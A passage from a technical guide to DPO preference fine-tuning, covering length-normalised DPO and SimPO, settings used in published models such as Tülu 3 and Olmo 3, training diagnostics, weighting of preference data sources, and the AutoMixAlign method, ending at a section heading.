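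Suppose the chosen answer has 400 tokens and a log-ratio of 8, and the rejected answer has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of 3. With β = 0.1, standard DPO gives a margin of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and counts the pair as correctly ordered. Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the answer's token count, which gives 0.02 and 0.03. With β = 5, the margin is 5 × (0.02 − 0.03) = −0.05, so the pair counts as slightly misordered.

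Standard and length-normalised DPO need very different values of β. In the length-normalised loss, β = 5 corresponds to a standard β of 0.1 for a 50-token answer and 0.01 for a 500-token answer. The usual value for standard DPO is 0.1, and copying it into the length-normalised loss would make the gradients tiny.

SimPO, short for Simple Preference Optimisation, also divides by length but drops the reference model:

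$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

The number γ is a target margin. With Swift's defaults of β = 2 and γ = 1, the expression inside σ is positive only when the chosen answer's average log-probability per token is more than 0.5 higher than the rejected one's. SimPO avoids computing reference values, but its loss has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyses why β and γ are hard to set and proposes a replacement. Swift adds an SFT term to SimPO by default, and users must set that term's coefficient to zero to get the original method.

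Lambert and colleagues also included SimPO in the UltraFeedback test mentioned earlier, in which scores depended so heavily on the settings. SimPO used a batch size of 128 and both versions of DPO used 32:

| Loss | β | Learning rate | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO, γ = 1 | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO, γ = 3 | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 52.9 |
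| Standard DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

Length-normalised DPO had the best score and was the only method to improve on the SFT model, so the team adopted it. But they tried six settings for it and only one for standard DPO, with three passes over the data. Cutting the passes from three to one raised the length-normalised score by 3.9 points, and standard DPO might have gained from the same change. The table is better evidence about overtraining than about length normalisation. Starting from β = 5, lowering the learning rate, making fewer passes and raising β to 10 or 15 all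 helped, and each limits how far the policy moves.

### Settings in published models

Tülu 3's 2024 settings are a reasonable starting point, and *Olmo 3* kept the same loss, β and batch size a year later. Ciarfaglia and colleagues instead used Anchored Preference Optimisation (APO), a variant of DPO whose loss depends on how each answer's likelihood has changed relative to the reference model, not only on the difference between the two answers.

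| Model | Loss | β | Peak learning rate | Passes | Batch size | Maximum tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B (2024) | Standard DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | – | 2,048 |
| Tülu 3 8B (2024) | Length-normalised | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 128 | 2,048 |
| Tülu 3 70B (2024) | Length-normalised | 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 128 | 2,048 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | Length-normalised | 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 128 | 16,000 |
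| Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) | Length-normalised | 5 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 128 | 8,000 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B (2025) | Length-normalised | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 128 | 16,000 |
| EngGPT2 16B (2026) | APO | – | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 128 | 16,000 |

The OLMo, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 runs all raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10% of training and then lowered it. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, which reasons at length before answering, used a learning rate less than a tenth of that for the Instruct model of the same size, which answers directly. The developers varied only the learning rate and the number of pairs, because they had found that scores rose to a peak and then fell with further training. Scores peaked at different points for different tasks, so no single stopping point suits every source in a mixture.

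After training, Ciarfaglia and colleagues also limited the model's movement away from the SFT model. They saved 16 checkpoints, one every 100 updates, and averaged the weights of some of them with those of the SFT model. Most combinations scored about the same. The one they kept gave most of the weight to the SFT model and a small, equal share to each of the other checkpoints.

### What to log

Training software reports the loss by default. These quantities together give a much better picture:

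| Quantity | Definition | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average of −log σ(margin) | Should start at 0.693 |
| Ranking accuracy | Share of pairs with a margin above 0 | A much higher value on training pairs than on held-out pairs suggests memorisation |
| Margin | Average implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one | Growth that continues after benchmark scores stop rising |
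| Log-probability of chosen answers | Average of log π_θ(y_w given x) | A fall below its starting value |
| Log-probability of rejected answers | Average of log π_θ(y_l given x) | A fall much steeper than any rise in the chosen answers |
| KL divergence | Average log-ratio of policy to reference model on answers that the policy has just written | A sudden rise |
| Answer length | Average number of tokens in the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts | A steady rise, which may reflect a bias towards long answers |
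| Results per source | Accuracy and margin on held-out pairs from each dataset, plus a benchmark for each skill | One source getting worse as the average improves |

Measuring the KL divergence and the answer length requires the policy to generate text, so most teams will do it no more than once every few hundred updates. The stored reference values cover only the answers in the dataset, so the developer has to load the reference model again to compute the KL divergence on the newly generated answers.

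Held-out pairs should come from prompts that do not appear in training. Datasets often contain several pairs for one prompt, so a random split would put near-copies in both the training and held-out sets. Results for each source matter because gains on a large source can hide losses on a small one. Suppose accuracy starts at 70% on every source. If a source with 90% of the pairs rises to 75% and a source with 10% falls to 50%, overall accuracy still rises to 72.5%.

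### Why loss and ranking accuracy are not enough

Ranking accuracy measures whether the policy has shifted towards the chosen answer relative to the reference model, but the shift may be too small to change what the policy writes. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, and the policy now gives them −58 and −55. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7, so the pair counts as correct. The rejected answer is still e³, or about 20, times as likely as the chosen one. Accuracy and margin also describe only answers in the dataset, whereas users see new answers that the policy writes. A policy can also rank pairs well by recognising style, as happened with the single-generator data that Curci and colleagues tested.

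When runs differ in β, the same loss can also reflect very different amounts of change to the model. With β = 0.1, an h of 5 gives a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474. With β = 0.01, the same loss requires an h of 50. Kruzhilov found runs with almost the same loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold.

Mahadik and colleagues found that validation loss can be a poor guide for choosing a run. On a scale where 0 is the best setting for a model and 1 the worst, the runs with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.53 across all benchmarks and 0.62 on chat benchmarks. For the smallest model, the run with the lowest loss used the worst setting for chat. Even among runs with the same β, lower loss went with better results at some model sizes and worse results at others.

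Benchmarks are a better guide, but they have to match the purpose of the model. Mostly the same settings were best across chat benchmarks, which use an AI judge, but the best settings often differed between tests with fixed answers, such as mathematics and common-sense questions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the chat tests as a group and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the fixed-answer tests. Developers therefore need to decide how much each skill matters before they start tuning.

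Short runs can reduce the computation needed for tuning. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings in the main experiments resembled the final one, with correlations between 0.63 for the largest model and 0.90 for the second smallest. A practical search would start several combinations of learning rate and β on the actual model and mixture, stop the weakest after a third of the run, and finish the rest. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the range was too narrow. In simulations based on the same runs, automatic search methods beat random choice when the computing budget was generous, but not when it covered only about two full runs.

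Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between repeated runs. When two settings score within a point of each other, repeating both with a different random seed is more useful than testing a third setting.

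## Weighting the preference data by hand

After setting the training parameters, the developer still has to choose each source's share of the mixture. The arithmetic is simple, but a share's effect can be very different from what its size suggests, and trial runs are expensive and noisy.

### The weighted loss

Suppose the pairs come from k sources. Source i is a dataset 𝒟ᵢ with nᵢ pairs, and its share is λᵢ, with all the shares adding up to 1. The weighted loss takes the average DPO loss on each source, multiplies it by the source's share and adds the results:

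$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}_i}-\log\sigma\big(m_\theta(x,y_w,y_l)\big)$$

Here m is the margin of a pair. Size-proportional mixing sets each share to nᵢ/N, where N is the total number of pairs. Every pair then has the same coefficient, 1/N, and the formula reduces to the ordinary DPO loss on the pooled data. Equal-share mixing sets every share to 1/k. In a hand-tuned mixture, people choose the shares after trial runs. Names vary between papers, and "uniform" is especially confusing because "uniform weighting" usually means size-proportional mixing, while "uniform sampling" means equal shares.

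Suppose a developer has 60,000 helpfulness pairs, 10,000 coding pairs and 30,000 safety pairs, and can afford to train on 100,000 samples. The shares determine how many times the run goes through each source:

| Mixture | Shares (helpfulness / coding / safety) | Passes over helpfulness | Passes over coding | Passes over safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size-proportional | 60 / 10 / 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
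| Equal-share | 33.3 each | 0.56 | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| Set by hand | 50 / 20 / 30 | 0.83 | 2 | 1 |

Both fixed rules make the weights depend on accidents of how the data was collected or stored. Under size-proportional mixing, helpfulness may dominate only because chat prompts are easy to collect. Under equal shares, the weights depend on how the data is divided into datasets. If the developer stored the coding pairs as two sources, one for Python and one for JavaScript, coding's total share would rise from a third to a half.

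### Loss weights and resampling

A developer can impose shares by weighting the loss or by resampling the data. With loss weights, the run goes through the pooled data once, and the code multiplies each pair's loss by λᵢN/nᵢ. With resampling, the code leaves the loss unchanged and draws some sources more often than others. In the example, the loss weights equal the passes in the table, so under equal shares each coding pair either counts 3.33 times as much or appears 3.33 times on average. For the same policy parameters, both methods produce the same average gradient.

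The methods differ in how often they repeat pairs. Under equal shares, resampling repeats the coding pairs and leaves out at least 44% of the helpfulness pairs. If the code draws pairs at random with replacement, it misses about 57% of the helpfulness pairs, so it's better to shuffle each source and work through it in order. Repeating a coding pair also has diminishing returns, because its margin has probably grown since the first time, which lowers its gradient weight.

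Repeating prompts is also no substitute for adding new ones. Lambert and colleagues expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by forming more pairs from the same answers to the same prompts. Average performance barely changed, and scores on some tests fell slightly, but increasing the number of different prompts brought clear gains on several benchmarks. Training three times on a small source is therefore worth much less than training once on a source three times the size.

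Loss weights avoid repetition but make the gradient noisier, because a few heavily weighted pairs can dominate a batch. Write qᵢ for source i's share of the pooled pairs. If gradients of single pairs are about equally large in every source, and vary much more than the averages do, the variance of the batch gradient compared with resampling is roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{loss weights}}}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{resampling}}}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\lambda_i^2}{q_i}$$

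For equal shares in the example, this ratio is 1.67, so a batch of 128 weighted pairs is about as noisy as a resampled batch of 77. For the 50/20/30 mixture, the ratio is only 1.12, so either method should work. But if a source supplies 1% of the pairs and the developer wants it to count for 20%, the ratio is about 4.6, and resampling would use each of the source's pairs 20 times in the length of one ordinary pass. Neither method makes up for having so little data from that source. In intermediate cases, the developer can combine the two, for example by giving the coding pairs two passes and a loss weight of 1.67.

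Loss weights are also easier to get wrong in code. Lambert and colleagues found a related bug in SFT. Their software averaged the loss over the tokens of each sub-batch, so splitting a batch differently changed how much each example counted. They fixed this by summing the loss instead. In weighted DPO, the equivalent mistake is to divide the loss of each sub-batch by the sum of its own weights. With one pair per sub-batch, the weight cancels, and each dataset silently goes back to counting in proportion to its size. A quick test is to split one fixed batch in several ways and check that the gradient stays the same.

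### Shares and actual influence

Even correctly implemented shares do not fix how strongly each source changes the policy, because a pair's gradient weight, σ(−m), shrinks as its margin grows. Suppose that midway through a run, the safety pairs have reached a margin of 3 and the helpfulness pairs a margin of 0.5. Their gradient weights are about 0.047 and 0.378. With shares of 30% and 50%, and gradients otherwise equal in size, the ratio of helpfulness's influence to that of safety is

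$$\frac{0.50\times0.378}{0.30\times0.047}\approx 13$$

The nominal ratio is 5 to 3. Moving ten percentage points from helpfulness to safety, so that each has 40%, would still leave the effective ratio at about 8 to 1. A source's share has its full effect at the start of training, when all margins are zero, but loses much of that effect if the policy learns the source quickly.

If the policy has learned what it can from the safety pairs, it makes sense for the remaining updates to come mostly from other pairs. But the developer should not assume that 30% of the learning is about safety, or that a larger share of safety pairs will fix a safety problem that appears late in the run.

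The average margin can also mislead. If half of the safety pairs have a margin of 6 and half have a margin of 0, the average margin is still 3, but the average gradient weight is 0.25, compared with 0.047 if every pair had a margin of 3. It is better to log each source's share multiplied by the average of σ(−m) over its pairs. This still doesn't account for differences in gradient size, and sources with long answers tend to produce larger gradients.

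### Training on each source alone

It is hard to predict how a source's share of the data will affect the model, so developers rely on trial runs. They first fix the training settings and the total number of samples, then train on each source alone and on the pooled data. Next they add or remove one source at a time and adjust the shares. They choose a mixture using validation tasks, then confirm it on held-out tasks with several random seeds.

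The single-source runs show what each dataset can improve and what it can harm. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports these runs for five public preference datasets, all with the same training settings. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on the Tülu 3 data. HumanEval has short programming problems, IFEval has instructions with constraints that a program can check, MATH has competition mathematics problems, and ARC-Challenge has school science questions. The overall average covers 14 benchmarks.

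| Preference data | HumanEval | IFEval | MATH | ARC-Challenge | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.9 | 72.5 | 12.1 | 55.0 | 50.1 |
| Tülu 3 | 67.2 | 80.4 | 22.7 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| ORPO mix | 64.6 | 71.7 | 20.4 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.6 | 71.6 | 18.8 | 56.9 | 51.4 |
| HelpSteer | 59.2 | 73.9 | 14.9 | 54.5 | 50.4 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 70.7 | 69.9 | 15.1 | 45.1 | 50.2 |

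Code-Preference-Pairs produced the best programming score of the five, but it also lowered the score on science questions by ten points and looks almost useless on average. A developer would want some of it in a mixture, but not too much. The result also depends on the model. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same SFT data, the code pairs raised HumanEval by a similar 12 points without any loss on ARC-Challenge.

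The comparison doesn't separate the effects of data quality and quantity, because the Tülu 3 set is much larger than the others and so gives more updates in one pass. The same problem would arise in the worked example. At a batch size of 128, one pass over the 10,000 coding pairs gives 78 updates and one pass over the 60,000 helpfulness pairs gives 469. To compare the sources fairly, the developer could train on 10,000 pairs from each.

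### Adding and removing sources

Lambert and colleagues developed the Tülu 3 mixture mainly by adding sources to a base and looking at the average score. They started with prompts from the SFT stage and ran most of the trials on the 8-billion-parameter model. These are the final mixtures, with shares calculated from the number of pairs. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with chatbots:

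| Source | Pairs | Share in 8B mixture | Share in 70B mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts, off-policy answers | 96,911 | 35.7% | 29.0% |
| SFT prompts, one on-policy answer per pair | 19,444 | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| Prompts with added constraints | 65,530 | 24.1% | 19.6% |
| WildChat prompts that contain constraints | 10,792 | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| WildChat prompts from the SFT stage | 17,207 | 6.3% | 5.1% |
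| WildChat prompts new to the model | 82,783 | – | 24.8% |
| UltraFeedback, cleaned | 41,635 | 15.3% | 12.5% |
| Persona prompts with constraints | 19,890 | 7.3% | – |

In the best-known hand-tuned DPO mixture, the trials determined which sources to include, and each included source's share was proportional to its size. Models trained on the final mixtures scored higher than those trained on UltraFeedback alone, by 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.3 points at 70 billion.

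The team generated three sets of preference pairs from invented personas, one each for mathematics, coding and instructions with constraints. When they added the sets to the base one at a time, only the instruction set improved both the average and the skill it was meant for. The mathematics and coding sets did not improve mathematics or coding, and they slightly lowered the average.

The trials also showed a trade-off between goals. For the prompts with added constraints, the team used a program to remove pairs whose chosen answer broke the constraints, which reduced the set from about 66,000 pairs to 26,000. Combining this filtered set with the persona instructions gave the best IFEval score but a slightly lower average. The team kept the unfiltered set because it offered an acceptable balance. The trials measured the trade-off, but the team still had to decide how much a gain in one skill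 was worth relative to a loss in another.

Most single sources had very little effect on the average score. One base mix of three sources averaged 61.59. Adding UltraFeedback prompts with newly generated answers gave 61.83, adding the new WildChat prompts gave 61.76, and adding the Daring Anteater dataset gave 61.29. All the published trials scored between 60.5 and 62.3.

To judge whether such differences are real, a developer needs to know how much scores vary between runs that differ only in their random seed. Lambert and colleagues measured this for SFT. At 8 billion parameters, the average scores of five runs ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. At 70 billion, those of three runs ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. If DPO runs vary as much, several of the effects above are no larger than the variation between seeds.

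Luck also inflates the best score in any search. Suppose 14 mixtures are equally good and the developer runs each one once. If scores vary as much as they did across the five smaller SFT runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 points, the best mixture would beat the average by about 0.2 points through luck alone. If they vary as much as they did across the three larger runs, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, it would beat the average by more than 2 points.

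Removing one source at a time can also understate a source's importance when sources overlap. The Tülu 3 set, for example, shares many pairs with UltraFeedback. If a developer drops UltraFeedback from a mixture of the two, results might change little because most of its content would remain, and the developer could wrongly conclude that UltraFeedback-style data do not matter. Removing duplicates first helps, as does replacing the dropped source with more samples from the others so that every run has the same length.

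### Olmo 3 and the use of cheaper trials

Olmo 3 used a tidier design for its SFT data, training on a base of 100,000 examples and then on the base plus up to 100,000 examples from one other source. Adding instructions with constraints, written for invented personas, raised IFEval from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered HumanEval from 35.4 to 25.0. Almost every source helped on at least one test, so the final SFT mixture included some of each. The same design works for DPO, but these results may not carry over, since SFT only trains a model to imitate answers.

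*Olmo 3* reports that experiments with long reasoning were computationally demanding, so the team chose the preference data for the Think models by first running mixing experiments on the Instruct model. They picked the three best sets of prompts, generated new answers with reasoning for each, and kept the mixture that worked best. This saves a lot of computation, but it assumes that the best mixtures for a model that answers directly include a good one for a model that reasons.

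The final mixture has 200,000 prompts from 21 sources, and a category's share of them was a poor guide to how much the model improved in it. Coding supplied 11.7% of the prompts and instructions with precise constraints 11.4%. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Think model scored 7.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but 2.0 points lower on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows such instructions.

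The answers probably account for much of the difference. The two Qwen models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers differed by 55 points on LiveCodeBench and 25 on IFEval, so the coding pairs may have given a clearer training signal. Raising the share of instruction pairs might not have helped. The later reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded answers that met the constraints, raised the IFEval score by 12 points.

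### Validation tasks and unseen tasks

A developer who compares many mixtures on the same benchmarks will gradually fit the mixture to those benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues therefore set aside a second group of tasks and did not look at its scores while developing Tülu 3. The table gives the change from the SFT model to the DPO model for one development task and one unseen task per skill:

| Skill | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
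|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +2.8 | −0.7 | +4.4 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning | −2.1 | +5.6 | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| Mathematics | +10.5 | +0.7 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Coding | −2.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +10.8 |
| Instructions with constraints | +8.3 | +6.3 | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The figures reflect the whole DPO stage, not just the choice of mixture. On average, the gains carried over to the unseen tasks, but in mathematics they almost vanished. The researchers think formatting was the main reason. The models had learned to write their reasoning and answers in LaTeX, which the development test often requires. On the unseen test, this often disrupted the reasoning and kept the scoring program from finding the answer. A team that looked only at the development score would have credited its mixture with a ten-point gain in mathematics.

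Some of the noise in such comparisons comes from the evaluation itself. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) evaluated an Olmo 3 checkpoint before and after DPO, with three runs each. After DPO, the standard deviation on individual benchmarks was between 0.3 and 1.4 points, while DPO raised the average over 11 benchmarks by only 1.2 points. The SFT checkpoint's scores varied by similar amounts even though the checkpoint was the same each time, so much of the variation must come from random sampling of the answers. Repeating the evaluation takes much less compute than repeating the training, so it should be done first. Training with new seeds is still necessary for the last two or three candidates.

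### UltraMix, a mixture selected by rules

Djuhera and colleagues built their own mixture, UltraMix, by applying rules to individual pairs from the five datasets. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled each prompt with a task category, a difficulty level and a quality rating. A separate reward model scored both answers in each pair. In all the datasets except Code-Preference-Pairs, it scored the rejected answer higher in roughly 20 to 30% of pairs.

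The first version kept pairs with a good or excellent prompt that was not very easy, if the reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. The chosen answer's reward also had to be above the 25th percentile of its dataset, or above the 80th for code pairs. The team set the stricter threshold for code to lower its share and keep it from dominating.

After they removed duplicates, 170,000 pairs remained, 37% fewer than in the Tülu 3 set. On the Llama model, this version beat the Tülu 3 set by only 0.2 points on average, and it was worse on IFEval, MATH and both coding tests. The quality filters had removed many requests for information and reasoning questions, so the team relaxed the rules. They first added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with prompts of only average quality but high rewards. The table gives the overall averages:

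| Preference data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | about 271,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With more mathematics and coding | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| Final UltraMix | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final UltraMix dataset is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 set and gave all eight models tested a higher average score, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Hand-written rules can therefore compete with a strong hand-picked mixture. However, the team revised the rules after seeing benchmark results and reported the final scores on the same 14 benchmarks. The other six models provide a partial check, and UltraMix led on them by 1.1 to 1.9 points. A set of unseen tasks, like the one used for Tülu 3, would have been a stronger test.

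It is also unclear what the last step did. According to the published breakdown, information requests rose from 33.4% to 38.7% of the data between the last two versions, but adding 3,000 pairs to 187,000 could raise any category by little more than one percentage point. Either the breakdown or the description of the step must be wrong. UltraMix also changed the shares and removed doubtful pairs at the same time, so its lead over the Tülu 3 set doesn't measure the value of better shares alone.

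### What a search costs

Trying every mixture quickly becomes impossible. If shares move in steps of 10%, the number of mixtures of k sources is the number of ways to divide ten units among them:

$$\binom{10+k-1}{k-1}$$

Dutulescu and colleagues give a recent estimate of what each trial costs. Their method weights individual tokens rather than sources, but they report that one ordinary full training run on about 209,000 pairs took around 40 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a complete search would take:

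| Sources | Mixtures | Mixtures with at least 10% of each source | GPU-hours for all mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 36 | 2,640 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 126 | 40,040 |
| 7 | 8,008 | 84 | 320,320 |

These figures assume one run per mixture, without repeated seeds, and leave out evaluation. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price *Olmo 3* uses for an H100, the search over five sources would cost about $80,000. The manual procedure for five sources might take 19 runs, or 760 GPU-hours, and cost about $1,500. A developer would do five single-source runs, one pooled run, five runs with one source removed, four with adjusted shares, and four more to repeat the two best mixtures with new seeds.

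Shorter trials would further reduce the compute needed. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of training settings after 30% of a run resembled the final one, but it would be risky to assume the same for mixtures, because a source that the policy learns quickly looks better early in the run than at the end, and the harm from repeating a small source appears late.

### Why experienced guesses are hard to beat

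An experienced developer starts with public mixtures that other teams have tested, and usually knows which sources are likely to do harm. Leaving out a bad source can raise the score by several points. Fine adjustments then bring much smaller gains, because the score changes slowly near its best value. If setting a source's share 10 percentage points away from the optimum lowers the score by 0.2 points, setting it 5 percentage points away would lower the score by only about 0.05.

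Confirming such a small gain takes many runs. Suppose the true difference between two mixtures is 0.2 points and the standard deviation between runs is 0.5. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the developer would need 50 runs of each mixture, or 4,000 GPU-hours in total. With a standard deviation of 0.13, as in the smaller Tülu 3 SFT runs, four runs of each would be enough. A team with enough compute for only ten runs should therefore use them to find harmful or missing sources, and accept roughly sensible shares.

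Guesses go wrong most often when the developer carries them over from another model. In the 8B trials for Tülu 3, WildChat prompts from the SFT stage worked better alone than combined with the new ones, but the best 70B mixture took a quarter of its pairs from the new prompts. The code pairs that harmed Llama's answers to science questions did not harm Qwen's. Changing the learning rate can also reverse the ranking of two mixtures, as it did for the 70B Tülu 3 model.

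Developers also tend to set shares by how much they care about a skill. But a source's usefulness depends on how much the model still has to learn from it and how clearly its pairs show the difference between preferred and rejected responses. A developer who values safety may give it 30% of a run when it needs only 10%, while an underweighted coding source still has margins near zero. Developers can see this in per-source logs midway through training, but hand-set shares normally stay fixed until the next run. Automatic methods such as AutoMixAlign try to improve on this by adjusting the shares during training.

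## Testing automatic weighting against a hand-tuned mixture

An automatic weighting method sets each data source's share of the mixture using training losses or a programmed search. It is worth using only if it beats what a developer could achieve by hand-tuning with the same compute. The papers on two recent methods for DPO, AutoMixAlign and a sampler based on bandit algorithms, mostly compare them with simple, untuned rules. Chen and colleagues, however, compared an automatic search with a hand-optimised mixture when they trained Thomson.

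### How AutoMixAlign sets the weights

*AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) first trains a separate specialist model on each source, using ordinary DPO. The specialist's loss shows how well the model can do on that source without competition from the others. The method records this loss for every pair in the source, then trains a single generalist on all the sources, aiming to match the specialists' losses.

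Write z for a pair, ℓ(θ, z) = −log σ(m) for its DPO loss at parameters θ, and θᵢ for the parameters of the specialist on source i. The clipped excess loss of the pair is

$$\mathcal{E}_i(\theta,z)=\max\{\ell(\theta,z)-\ell(\theta_i,z),\,0\}$$

Suppose the specialist reached a margin of 2 on a pair, for a loss of 0.127, and the generalist has a margin of 0.5, for a loss of 0.474, so the excess is 0.347. If the generalist's margin later rises to 2.5, its loss drops to 0.079, the clipped excess is zero, and the pair no longer contributes to the gradient. The clip therefore makes the specialist's margin on each pair the target for the generalist. IPO also sets a finite target margin, but it uses the same one for every pair.

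The generalist minimises the largest average excess among the k sources:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{i}\;\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{D}_i}\mathcal{E}_i(\theta,z)\;=\;\min_\theta\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{D}_i}\mathcal{E}_i(\theta,z)$$

The weights α are non-negative and add up to 1. The two forms are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on its largest term. The second form is easier to train, since the code can move the weights a little at each step instead of jumping from one source to another.

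Using the excess instead of the plain loss matters when some sources are noisier than others. If 20% of a source's labels are wrong at random, the average loss of a model that has learned the true preferences cannot fall below about 0.50. A method that prioritised the source with the highest plain loss could spend most of the run on that source without reducing its loss. The specialist's loss would also be high there, so the excess would be small. This protection is incomplete because Corrado and colleagues train each specialist for three passes and measure its loss on the same pairs. If a specialist has memorised wrong labels, the generalist can match its loss only by memorising them too.

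The method has two versions. In the reweighting version, each batch contains about the same number of pairs from every source, and α multiplies each source's loss. After each batch, the code multiplies a source's internal weight qᵢ by the exponential of its average clipped excess and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then mixes in a small equal share so that no source disappears:

$$q_i\leftarrow\frac{q_i\,e^{\bar{\mathcal{E}}_i}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\bar{\mathcal{E}}_j}},\qquad \alpha_i=0.9\,q_i+\frac{0.1}{k}$$

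Suppose two sources start with equal weights and have average excesses of 0.10 and 0.05. Each step multiplies the ratio of their internal weights by e^0.05, or about 1.05. If the excesses stayed the same for 50 steps, the ratio would reach 12 and the first source would have 88% of the weight. In practice its excess shrinks as it gains weight, which slows the shift.

In the resampling version, α is the probability of drawing a pair from each source, and all drawn pairs count equally. The update divides the average excess by qᵢ, a correction from bandit theory for rarely sampled sources. A batch of 256 will nearly always contain pairs from every source, and the rule as printed then settles where the internal weights are proportional to the excesses. In the example, the first source then gets 65% of the draws and the second gets 35%.

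Resampling wastes less computation than reweighting when the weights are very unequal. Corrado and colleagues showed this with 10,000 safety pairs and ten copies of the same 250 coding pairs, treating each copy as a separate source. Reweighting drew one pair in eleven from the safety data, about 1,136 in the whole run, and at most 90% of the model's answers were non-toxic. Resampling soon raised the share of safety pairs, and the proportion of non-toxic answers reached almost 100%. Reweighting therefore keeps some of the weakness of equal-share mixing, because its results still depend on how the developer divides the data.

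In theory, the gap between each version and the minimax solution shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. For reweighting, this follows from a 2019 proof by Sagawa and colleagues, and Corrado and colleagues prove it for resampling. Both proofs assume a convex loss, but a language model's loss is not convex.

### Three tests on Zephyr 7B

Corrado and colleagues trained the SFT version of Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, on three combinations of datasets. Every run used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. They measured helpfulness with IFEval and AlpacaEval, coding with HumanEval and MBPP (another set of short programming problems), and harmlessness with Toxigen, which gives the percentage of non-toxic answers. The table shows the average over the benchmarks that belong to each combination:

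| Training | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 36.08 | 31.85 | 39.18 |
| Best single specialist | 38.82 | 45.23 | 46.97 |
| Size-proportional mixing | 35.14 | 49.37 | 50.95 |
| Equal-share mixing | 35.47 | 53.21 | 44.96 |
| Equal average of the specialists' parameters | 39.43 | 50.51 | 51.50 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 41.75 | 53.50 | 54.38 |
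| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 40.19 | 53.81 | 53.18 |

AutoMixAlign had the highest average in every column. The paper's headline improvement of up to 9.42% is a difference in percentage points between AutoMixAlign's score of 54.38 and the weaker fixed rule's 44.96. The gain over size-proportional mixing on all three goals is 3.43 points. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the better version of AutoMixAlign scores 0.60 points higher than equal-share mixing.

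In the first column, AutoMixAlign scores 6.28 points higher than the better fixed rule, but both fixed rules left the model worse than it was before DPO. They cut its MBPP score from 49.9 to about 37, even though the specialist trained only on the coding pairs improved its scores on both coding benchmarks. A developer who saw these results would have changed the data shares or shortened the run rather than keep either model. Neither rule is a hand-tuned mixture, so the experiment can't show whether AutoMixAlign would beat one.

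AutoMixAlign also needs twice the training steps of plain DPO, because training all the specialists takes as many updates as one ordinary run on the pooled data. With the same compute, a developer could train a model under each fixed rule and keep the better one, so the better rule is the right comparison. In practice, the extra compute may be smaller, because a developer who follows the manual procedure already trains on each source alone and could use those models as the specialists.

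### How much of the gain comes from the weights

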